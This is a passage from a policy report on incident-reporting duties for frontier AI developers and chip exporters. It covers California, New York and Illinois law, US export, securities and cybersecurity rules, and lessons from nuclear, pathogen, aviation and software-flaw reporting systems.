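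New York could require more reporting under its existing law. Its new office can write rules, and the act specifically allows it to consider requiring information after a critical safety incident, along with other reporting that would promote safety and transparency. The office might use this power to require reports of thefts that injured nobody, although a developer could challenge such a rule for widening a definition that the legislature deliberately narrowed.

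### What officials have received and must publish

California's developers file their reports through a secure online portal run by the state's cybersecurity centre, part of the Office of Emergency Services. The public can also use the portal, so Hugging Face could have reported the July break-in itself. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. In May 2026 the portal's page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, included instructions for submitting a report but not the number of reports received.

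California law exempts incident reports from public records requests. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General to share the reports with legislators and the governor but does not require it, although CalMatters (2025) wrote that the office would do so, perhaps with trade secrets removed. When sharing reports, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The public might therefore learn that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in only if OpenAI or an official disclosed it.

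The office must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of anonymised, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, or public safety or national security. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, showed none filed as of 7 August 2026. The Attorney General must produce a separate summary of reports from employees.

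Anonymity will be hard to achieve because few companies train models this large. If the summary described one incident in which hundreds of agents attacked another company, readers would know which developer was involved. Without those details, the summary might show only that one developer had reported one incident. A summary that listed no incidents would also be hard to interpret, because developers might have had none, missed those that occurred, or decided that what happened did not meet the definition.

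The public may wait longer in Illinois, where the first summary is due on 1 January 2029. An incident reported in January 2027 could stay out of official publications for almost two years. The European rules require no such summary. If the AI Office publishes nothing, outsiders can't conclude that it has received no reports, because the Act requires it to protect confidential business information.

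### Verification and pending changes

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that California has no systematic way to check whether developers comply, and that enforcement will depend on news reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Mythos Preview case suggests that journalists can sometimes uncover incidents, but in that case they had a source who wanted to talk. An incident known only to a few loyal employees would be much less likely to come out.

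A year after California passed SB 53, a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, took a more favourable view of the law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a critical first step that relies on developers to manage risks and disclose evidence while allowing government bodies to verify their claims. It adds that California must ensure that developers report enough information on serious incidents, and must decide how to sort the reports it receives. Americans for Responsible Innovation is right that the power to verify is weak in the text of the law. Contributors to the Carnegie report also had close ties to those involved. By the time it was published, one worked for the Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic.

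From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks, including their procedures for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents. These audits will help verify some of the companies' claims, and an auditor could discover that a company had failed to report something. But the audit tests compliance with the framework, and the reporting rule does not require companies to report a theft of model weights that injures no one.

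California's built-in review may not change what triggers a report either. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page asks for public comments on the same three terms. The department does not have to review the definition of "critical safety incident", so legislators who wanted it to include theft without injury would have to take up the question themselves.

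The federal government could also change or replace the state rules. President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it.

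California, New York and Illinois can each let developers meet the state's reporting rules by following a federal rule, if the federal government adopts one at least as strict. New York would still require developers to send it a copy of every federal incident report at the same time as they sent the report to federal officials. California's law has no such requirement, so its Office of Emergency Services might have to rely on federal officials to learn about an incident at a California company. Illinois would accept the federal rules only if they also required independent audits.

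## What export, securities and cybersecurity law adds

Several laws that are not specific to AI can also require a company to report an incident. Export controls cover chips and servers, and securities law covers companies that sell shares to the public. Cybersecurity and privacy laws cover important industries and almost anyone who holds personal data. These laws can apply even when nobody is hurt, so they cover some incidents that the state AI laws don't. Most of the resulting reports are confidential.

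### When a chip seller learns of a violation

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, does not generally require anyone to report diversion. Under *Part 764*, the enforcement chapter of the export regulations, a person who learns of a violation "may" notify BIS, but the provision expressly imposes no reporting requirement.

Anyone who knows that an item was part of a violation may not sell, move, store, finance or service it. If a server maker learned from a repair request from Shenzhen that a server had been diverted, it would break the law by repairing it, but could legally refuse the job without telling anyone.

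A company needs permission to keep handling such goods, and must describe the violation to get it. According to BIS's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure*, anyone can apply, including a firm that did nothing wrong. Enforcement staff will normally recommend approval if the applicant only wants to return the item to the United States.

Companies must also update statements they have made to BIS or in export documents, notifying the bureau in writing as soon as they learn that a material fact or intention has changed. A seller whose licence application said its servers would stay in Malaysia would have to report a plan to move them. The regulations set no end date for this duty, though lawyers could dispute whether it covers a resale years after delivery. Sellers made fewer such statements while exports to Malaysia needed no licence.

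### Self-disclosure

A company that may have broken the export rules itself can make a *voluntary self-disclosure*. BIS treats this as a reason to reduce a penalty, and deliberately hiding a significant violation as a reason to increase it. The company sends a short notice as soon as possible, reviews its exports (usually those of the previous five years) and has 180 days to submit a full account. If a shipment has left illegally but officials could still stop it, the company should contact them at once. Companies can group minor errors into a quarterly submission, which BIS promises to answer within 60 days.

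A company's disclosure to BIS earns credit only if it arrives before the government has learned of the matter from someone else and begun an inquiry. Senior management must also have authorised it. This condition is awkward when senior managers are the suspects, as in the Super Micro case, where prosecutors accuse a co-founder. A compliance officer who went to BIS without approval would be an informant, and the company could not claim credit for the report.

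Disclosure to BIS does not prevent a prosecution. Companies should report possible criminal violations to the Justice Department's National Security Division, according to Akin's *DOJ National Security Division Clarifies Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process* (2026).

The public usually hears of a self-disclosure only when officials announce the outcome. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First Declination* (2026) reports that on 17 June 2026 the Justice Department said it would not charge the German technology company Bosch, which had disclosed possible violations by two subsidiaries. BIS still imposed a $36 million penalty, according to Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy*. Exyte, which builds semiconductor plants, disclosed its violations and paid $1.5 million,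 while the maximum penalty was over $5 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026). A disclosure that ends with a warning letter normally leaves no public record, so these cases can't show how often chip sellers come forward.

### The chip rule of November 2026

The newest export rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November and introduced the licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, but exporters must file monthly reports on the chips they send to these buyers.

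Each report is due on the first business day of the following month, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its computing performance, the quantity and the date. It doesn't have to include serial numbers, so officials who found a chip in Shenzhen might not be able to match it to a report. The exporter also doesn't have to confirm that earlier shipments are still where it sent them.

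A report on a shipment of 1 December 2026 would be due on 4 January 2027, almost five weeks later. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that $510 million of servers went to China in about three weeks. A Southeast Asian buyer like the one in that case would now need a licence, so officials would at least see its name before the servers left.

The rule also covers remote use. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on chip shipments. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide more than 12 million units of *total processing performance* to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 of them, or 95 servers.

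Exporters must get information about how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre won't provide it, BIS will presume that the exporter knows of the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Data centres that exceeded the limit before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will learn from their applications of rentals it may not have known about, but the rule does not provide for publishing the applications. Companies that supply computing only for systems that recommend products or content need no licence but must file an online report.

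### Were the earlier rentals already illegal?

Before the interim final rule, Chinese companies could rent advanced chips abroad, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). BIS now claims that some of these arrangements were already illegal. Holland & Knight reports that BIS bases this claim on an older rule against exporting chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. On this reading, the older rule covered a data centre in Malaysia if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of its computing power. BIS tells companies that violated the older rule to disclose the violation themselves.

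Many companies will have understood the law differently. BIS advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that authority. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about past rentals contestable, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks them as a retroactive ban.

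BIS could reply that its old advice was about the rental, while its current claim is about the earlier shipment of the chips. The two positions are compatible, but few sellers in 2023 would have guessed that a lawful rental could make the shipment illegal. A seller must now decide whether to admit to a violation it may not have committed or stay silent and risk a higher penalty.

### Banks and informants

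American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. The duty generally applies to transactions of $5,000 or more. A bank must file within 30 days of detecting the facts that prompt the report, or 60 days if it cannot identify a suspect. In 2023 FinCEN and BIS asked banks to mark reports about export evasion with a common keyword so that investigators could find them.

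Federal law forbids a bank to reveal that it has filed such a report. A bank that saw the China-linked transfers to Hao Global, the Texas chip smuggler's company, had good reason to file one, but the public is unlikely to learn whether any bank did.

Informants can send tips to BIS, but these do not guarantee a reward, anonymity or immunity, according to Friling Law's *OFAC And BIS Violations* (2026). FinCEN pays rewards for tips about certain violations of banking and sanctions law. A bank employee who reported that managers had ignored Hao Global's transfers might qualify, while a warehouse worker who saw colleagues relabelling chips would have a weaker claim. The worker might try the Justice Department's pilot programme, which covers some import and export violations, according to National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations*. The pending Stop Stealing Our Chips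 Act would create rewards aimed at such cases.

### What hacked companies must report

The table sets out the main duties that follow a break-in.

| Source of the duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rule (Form 8-K, Item 1.05) | A listed company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material | Four business days after the decision | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The whole filing, at once |
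| US critical infrastructure law (CIRCIA), as proposed in 2024 | A covered company reasonably believes that a substantial incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Anonymised quarterly findings |
| EU's NIS2 directive | A significant incident at a company in a covered industry | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | National authority or response team; affected customers where appropriate | Only what the authority or company releases |
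| EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) | A breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | Data protection authority; the people concerned if the risk is high | Usually only notices to those people |
| California's breach law | Someone acquires certain personal data, such as names with driving licence numbers | 30 days | The residents concerned; the Attorney General if there are more than 500 | Sample notices on the Attorney General's website |
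| Contract | Whatever the parties agreed | Often one to three days | The customer | Nothing, unless a party publishes it |

Only the securities rule, which took effect in December 2023, requires a company to disclose an incident publicly. The company must decide without unreasonable delay whether the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. If it is, the company must disclose it within four business days of that decision. The Attorney General can delay disclosure if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

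Materiality depends on the company as well as on the theft. If Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $1 billion training a model that was then stolen, the training cost would be less than 0.3% of a year's revenue. Alphabet would also have to consider harm to its reputation and competitive position, but it could plausibly conclude that the theft wasn't material. A small listed developer that lost the same model would almost certainly have to file, although the danger to the public would be the same.

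Some companies report incidents under Item 1.05 before they know whether they are material. In January 2024 Microsoft used it to report that Russian hackers had read some of its executives' emails, while stating that the incident had not had a material impact. SEC staff later asked companies to report such incidents under a different heading, so that investors could tell which ones were material. In May 2025 five banking associations asked the SEC to withdraw the rule, arguing among other things that criminals had used it to pressure victims. In November 2023, before the rule took effect, a ransomware gang had complained to the SEC that one of its victims had not reported the attack.

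Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but the duty to report begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version and moved its target to May 2026. The table uses the proposal's terms, which may differ in a final rule. The proposal covers companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, if they exceed the government's size limits for small businesses. It could therefore cover a large AI developer, and the theft of the developer's weights could count as a substantial loss of confidentiality. CISA would have to keep the report confidential.

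In the EU, NIS2 covers cloud and data-centre companies, among others. Under a 2024 regulation that applies the directive to digital companies, an incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, the theft of the company's trade secrets. A cloud provider whose own secret model weights were stolen would therefore have to warn the authorities within 24 hours, even if nobody was hurt. This rule is stronger than the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. However, a developer could dispute whether offering a hosted model makes it a cloud provider. National governments also have to write the directive into their own law, and many missed the October 2024 deadline.

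Personal-data laws apply to the largest number of companies but often cover the least important part of an AI incident. The GDPR defines personal data broadly enough to include a chat transcript that identifies its author. American state laws usually list specific items, such as social security numbers, so they may not cover the same transcript. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's deadline for reporting breaches to authorities to 96 hours, and requiring those reports only when the risk to people is high.

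### From Fireworks to Notion

Most of these laws place the main duty on the company whose customers or investors are affected, and that company may depend on a supplier to tell it what happened. After the second break-in at Fireworks AI, which hosted models for Notion, Notion's customers did not hear about it for more than two weeks. *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (UA.News, 2026) gives the dates for Notion.

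| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 October | Intruders reach Fireworks' development machines |
| 30 October | Cursor, another customer, warns its own users about a related incident |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion, and the breach appears to affect only synthetic test data |
| 3 November | Notion cuts its connection and deletes its files at Fireworks |
| 6 November | Fireworks warns Notion that real customer data may be affected |
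| 8 November | Notion has a final list of the exposed data |
| 9 November | Notion begins telling its customers, and Fireworks publishes an updated notice |

Cursor's users therefore learned of a related problem three days before Fireworks contacted Notion. Notion then took another week to find out whose data was involved. In a notice quoted in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), Notion explained that it had used Fireworks partly to sort customers' AI requests into categories. The transcripts did not contain authors' names but did contain everything users had typed, including any passwords.

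European law allows for such delays. Under the GDPR, a supplier that handles data for another company must tell that company about a breach "without undue delay". The 72-hour deadline for notifying the authorities starts when the company responsible for the data becomes aware of the breach. If a German firm kept its staff's notes in Notion, Notion would normally be its supplier and Fireworks would be Notion's. If Notion told the firm on 9 November, the firm would have until 12 November to notify the German authorities, 19 days after the intruders reached Fireworks' development machines.

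Fireworks told law enforcement and the customers it considered affected. In the first October breach, the intruders had also reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Fireworks did not publish a list of those customers. A customer that lost an unfinished model could keep the loss private unless another law or a contract required disclosure.

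A company that deals directly with its users can disclose an incident faster. NEAR AI, which sells private computing, published its *Security Incident Report* (2026) on 9 November, the day after an intruder was able to watch requests on one of its servers. The company admitted that the intruder could have seen even requests in its confidential mode. It notified the roughly 100 users whose account details the intruder had downloaded, and said it would notify regulators where required.

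### OpenAI's 2023 breach

OpenAI kept a breach from the public for more than a year. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models.

According to the newspaper, OpenAI executives told employees and the board about the breach in April 2023 but decided not to announce it publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its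 secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him and said his security concerns were not the reason.

OpenAI probably had no legal duty to announce the breach, because it was not a listed company, the stolen material was not personal data, and no AI law required a report. But OpenAI had decided who the hacker was, and no outsider could check that judgement while the breach was secret.

The company acted differently in November 2025, when an intruder copied data from Mixpanel, a supplier that analysed how people used OpenAI's website for programmers. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the stolen dataset on 25 November, and OpenAI published a notice the next day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Warns of Mixpanel Data Breach Impacting API Users*. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no conversations or passwords. OpenAI's customers had more reason to worry about the 2025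 breach, but the 2023 material would have been more valuable to a rival developer or a foreign intelligence service.

### Incidents that fall between the laws

Suppose an intruder copies the weights of a private American developer's best model. Nobody is hurt, and the developer has no European customers. The state AI laws, the securities rule and the breach laws do not require a report. CIRCIA would require one only if its final rule were in force and covered the developer.

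If the intruder also copied a spreadsheet with the names and social security numbers of 600 Californian employees, the developer would have to notify them and the state's Attorney General. The notice could describe the spreadsheet without mentioning the model.

Export law does not fill this gap either. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export control on the weights of advanced models. BIS never enforced it and removed it in the November 2026 rule. The control would not have required a victim to report a theft, but it would have given prosecutors another possible charge against someone who sent the weights abroad.

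Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100 chips in a Malaysian data centre that already has 5,000 of them and has no other Chinese customers. The rental is about 11 million units, just under the limit, and uses far less than half of the centre's capacity. It is probably lawful, and nobody has to report it. A training run that took 8,000 such chips 30 days would take 700 chips about 343 days, if they worked equally efficiently. A larger rental would need a licence if the data centre knew who its customer was, but the customer could try to hide its identity behind a shell company.

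## Reporting systems for nuclear material, pathogens, aviation and software flaws

Under the laws described so far, a developer may not have to tell anyone when someone copies its best model. Other fields have spent decades deciding who must report a loss, an accident or a flaw, and how much the public should learn. Regulators of nuclear material and dangerous pathogens require each holder to keep an *inventory*, a record of what it should have, so a theft can show up as a difference between the record and what is in storage. Pilots and programmers instead report problems that someone has noticed, such as a near collision or a weakness in a program.

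Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and health care, to find lessons for AI incident reporting. They found that most systems aim either to learn from mistakes or to hold companies accountable, because a company that fears a fine will not report its errors voluntarily. They studied harm that AI systems cause, not attacks on them, so their conclusions apply less to stolen weights and smuggled chips.

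| System | Who reports | Trigger | Who sees the report | Protection for the reporter | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident and Trafficking Database | Governments, voluntarily | Nuclear or other radioactive material outside official control | Participating governments; some international bodies, in part | Each government chooses what to submit | Yearly factsheet of totals |
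| US Federal Select Agent Program | Registered laboratories, by law | Theft, loss or release of a listed pathogen or toxin | The programme's two agencies; the FBI for losses | No general protection from penalties | Yearly totals |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, voluntarily | Anything they think made flying less safe | NASA staff | NASA removes names; the regulator waives some penalties | Searchable reports without names |
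| National Transportation Safety Board | Aircraft operators, by law | An accident or listed serious incident | The board's investigators | Courts cannot use the board's report in a damages suit | Evidence, probable cause and recommendations |
| CVE list and US list of exploited flaws | Researchers and software makers, mostly voluntarily | A flaw; for the US list, proof that attackers use it | Usually the software's maker, then everyone | Many makers promise not to sue | Every entry |

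### Nuclear material

In the early 1990s police began to catch people smuggling nuclear material, much of it from the former Soviet Union. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, responded in 1995 by setting up the Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB). It covers material that someone has stolen, lost, dumped, found or tried to sell, as well as scams in which sellers pass off harmless material as nuclear.

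Each participating government appoints a contact, who gathers the facts from police, customs and regulators and sends the IAEA a form. The database's terms encourage governments to report within 24 hours, but the IAEA's *Guidelines for the ITDB States' Points of Contact* (2023) says they rarely do. The agency then alerts the contacts in the other participating countries, who can compare markings on material seized in their own countries with those in earlier reports.

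Joining the database does not oblige a country to report. A country that has not joined may also report, but it cannot read other countries' reports, which gives it a reason to join. International bodies such as Interpol and the World Customs Organization also have access, according to Nuclear Engineering International, though the guidelines limit what they can see.

The IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)*, a public description of the system, explains how the agency sorts incidents by their connection to trafficking or malicious use. The table combines 2024 figures from IAEA (2025) with totals from Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) and Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026).

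| Group | Connection to trafficking or malicious use | Incidents, 1993–2025 | Share | Incidents reported in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Confirmed or likely | 359 | 8% | 3 |
| II | Too little information to tell | 1,120 | 24% | 21 |
| III | Absent or unlikely | 3,147 | 68% | 123 |
| Total | | 4,626 | 100% | 147 |

Most incidents result from carelessness, such as a hospital's radiation source ending up in scrap metal. Because governments report these too, readers can see how few incidents involve smuggling. AI developers' threat reports leave out the ordinary cases, so readers cannot make that comparison.

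The yearly totals are less informative. Governments reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 the year before, but the IAEA attributes the rise to late reports of older incidents. Only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025. The factsheet cannot show whether the other 111 had no incidents, failed to notice them or kept them quiet.

The database helps show where controls fail. Governments have reported 730 thefts and attempted thefts since 1993, almost 55% of them during authorised transport. That share was nearly 70% in the past decade. According to Physics Today, the material from more than half of the transport thefts has not been recovered. Most seizures of potentially weapons-usable material involved grams, and the last seizure of kilograms was in 1994. According to the factsheet, the number of successful sales is unknown because neither buyer nor seller has a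 reason to report one.

A separate and compulsory system of accounts lies behind these voluntary reports. Under agreements with the IAEA, governments keep records of their nuclear material, and operators regularly calculate how much is missing:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 400, ships 380 and ends with 117, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. The cause may be theft, metal stuck in pipes or a weighing error. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch plant near Moscow, took home about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in small amounts over several months. The plant accepted losses of about 3% as normal, and he kept within that allowance. Police found the uranium by accident, after they arrested him with neighbours who had stolen some batteries.

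### Pathogens

The United States regulates laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, which it calls *select agents*. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department's animal and plant health service run the programme together. Laboratories must register, keep inventories and admit only people the government has cleared.

A laboratory that discovers the theft or loss of an agent must tell the Federal Select Agent Program and the police immediately and send a written report within seven days, even if it has since found the agent. It must also report a *release*, which includes a worker's exposure as well as an escape past containment equipment. The Program's *Report to Congress* (2021) cites two 2002 laws that require the health and agriculture secretaries to tell Congress each year how many such reports they received.

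The Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered institutions in 2024, according to its annual report summary. They reported no thefts and nine losses. One laboratory found its missing material, and the other eight losses were mistakes in the records. The laboratories also reported 273 releases, none of which led to illness, death or spread outside the laboratory.

In 2018, laboratories reported eight losses, 193 releases and no thefts, according to a government letter published by Judicial Watch, a conservative campaign group. The letter defines a loss as a failure to account for material and says that the programme refers every loss to the FBI, which found no link to a crime that year. The later rise to 273 releases could mean that laboratories had more accidents or reported more of them.

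Officials made 196 inspections in 2024, so a laboratory that hid a theft risked discovery. The absence of reported thefts is therefore stronger evidence than it would be if laboratories could simply report what they liked. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares seven American security regimes and suggests three for AI developers. The strictest of these would also back up incident reports with inspections and government attempts to break into the developers' systems.

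The Federal Select Agent Program published its 2024 totals in September 2025, and the dates in the CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* show that this delay was typical. A theft in January could therefore take 20 months to appear in the annual report, though Congress and the FBI might know sooner.

Of these examples, pathogens are the most like model weights because they can be copied. A scientist can take a drop from a vial and grow the bacteria elsewhere without changing the number of vials. In 2009 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, concluded that counting vials of pathogens was unreliable and counterproductive. It recommended controlling access to the stocks instead. Counts also miss unrecorded vials. That year the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick found more than 9,000 vials that were not in its database.

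The government therefore relies heavily on vetting people. In 2024, 8,902 people had active security clearances under the programme, and officials denied access to 18. Vetting cannot stop a cleared scientist from changing his mind, but it limits how many people investigators need to consider after a theft.

### Aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

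The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then set up a system for confidential reports. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the space agency NASA has handled the reports since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). A pilot who misreads an altitude, for example, can describe the event to NASA, whose analysts may phone for details. The analysts then remove identifying information, return a dated slip as proof of the report and add many of the accounts to a public database. If a report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA can warn the FAA or the airport without naming the reporter.

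The pilot gains some protection in return. If the FAA learns of the mistake in another way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine him or suspend his licence provided that:

- the mistake was accidental and involved neither a crime nor an accident;
- it did not show that he was unfit to fly;
- the FAA had not found him in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
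- he reported the mistake within ten days.

By 2023 the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) had received more than two million reports, an average of over 40,000 a year. Wei and Heim call it the gold standard for voluntary reporting. They attribute its success to the protection it offers reporters and to NASA's lack of regulatory power, and note that the FAA involved the industry early in the design.

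ASRS collects mostly *near misses*, events that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim cite a health care estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event, so a system that records only harm loses most of the chances to learn. But because reporting is voluntary, the reports cannot show how common a mistake is. If reports of misread altitudes double, pilots may be making more errors, or they may be reporting more of them after reading an article on the subject.

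Accidents follow a different procedure. An aircraft operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, of any death, serious injury, substantial damage to the aircraft, or listed serious incident, such as a fire in flight. The operator must also preserve the wreckage and recordings. The board handles roughly 1,200 civil aviation accidents in the United States each year, most of them involving small private aircraft. It cannot fine anyone, but the FAA must respond to its recommendations within 90 days.

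Evidence can still disappear. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The cockpit recorder kept only two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the emergency. AI companies that delete their logs after a few weeks can lose evidence in the same way.

The board lets manufacturers, airlines and unions take part in investigations because it needs their expertise, but it controls what they may say. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information from the Alaska Airlines investigation after the company discussed unpublished details with reporters.

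### Software flaws

A flaw in widely used software can affect thousands of organisations, which need a common way to refer to it. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which began in 1999 with 321 entries, gives each flaw a number. More than 400 organisations, including large software makers, can now assign these numbers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pays for the list, and the non-profit MITRE runs it. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract was about to lapse, and CISA extended it at the last moment.

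The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list of software flaws gained about 40,000 entries in 2024. A CVE entry mainly identifies a flaw, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds severity scores and other analysis in a separate database. NIST fell far behind that year, which left many new entries without a severity score.

Researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the maker in private and agree on an *embargo*, a period of secrecy while the maker writes a fix. This practice is called *coordinated disclosure*. Google's research team, for example, normally gives makers 90 days before it publishes. The deadline puts pressure on a maker that would rather ignore the problem. Researchers can gain public credit and sometimes a reward, and customers get a fix at about the time attackers learn of the flaw.

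An embargo can fail when too many people know about a flaw, or when attackers find it themselves. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to record events. Details became public 15 days later, before most users could install a fix. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told it about the flaw promptly. Reporting to the software's developers first was normal practice, but the government also wanted early notice, which could be useful for spying as well as defence.

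No organisation can immediately fix all 40,000 software flaws reported each year. In November 2021 CISA began a public list of flaws that attackers were already using, and ordered federal civilian agencies to repair them by set dates. To be listed, a flaw must have a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. By the end of 2025 the list had nearly 1,500 entries, about 0.5% of all CVE entries.

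### Which features suit AI

The table sets out how far the main features of these systems would work for the three kinds of AI asset.

| Feature | Weights | Hosted models | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory count | No, because the original stays in place | No, because there is no stock to count | Yes |
| Vetting people with access | Yes | Yes for staff, but impractical for all customers | Yes for buyers and data-centre staff |
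| Duty to report before anyone is hurt | Yes, if signs of copying are enough | Yes, for a list of specific events | Yes, when chips go missing |
| Confidential reports by staff | Yes, for lapses in security | Yes, for failed tests and ignored alerts | Partly, since relabelling goods is a crime |
| Independent investigation | Depends on surviving logs | Yes, because transcripts hold much of the evidence | Needs the host country's consent abroad |
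| Shared identifiers | Yes, for leaked files | Yes, for attack methods and operators | Yes, through serial numbers |
| Secrecy until a fix is ready | No fix exists for a stolen copy | Yes, but fixes are often partial | Only while officers can still stop a shipment |

#### Chips

Chips are easier to account for than uranium. A data centre can count 8,000 chips exactly, but a nuclear plant has to estimate how much uranium is in liquids, powders and pipes. Chips can only be taken whole, so a thief could not keep thefts within the margin of error, as Smirnov did with uranium.

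A useful model is the US rules on pathogen transfers, which require a laboratory to confirm a shipment within two business days of receiving it and to report one that is more than 48 hours late. The Commerce Department's November 2026 chip rule requires monthly reports from exporters but no matching report from buyers. If an exporter reported sending 100 servers and the data centre reported receiving 92, officials could ask about the other eight.

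This would not catch a buyer that lied. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the buyer was part of the scheme, so it could have confirmed every server before sending them all to China. Nuclear inspectors guard against such deception by weighing containers and measuring the radiation inside, rather than only counting them, and by using seals and cameras to monitor stored material between visits. The equivalent for servers is to switch them on and read the chips' electronic serial numbers. However, nuclear inspectors have rights of access under international agreements, whereas American officials must ask permission to check a warehouse in Malaysia.

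A duty to report missing chips would help prosecutors even if smugglers ignored it. They now have to show that a dealer knew where diverted servers were going. With a reporting duty, they could also charge a dealer who knew that 500 servers had vanished and did not report it. Honest data-centre operators would file most reports, and many would concern clerical errors, as eight of the nine pathogen losses in 2024 did.

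For chips, the closest equivalents to CISA's list are two lists that the Commerce Department publishes. One names foreign companies that need a licence to receive certain American goods, and the other names foreign companies whose identity or use of the goods the department could not confirm. A smuggler can get round both by registering a new company, so exporters still have to check who owns a buyer.

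#### Weights

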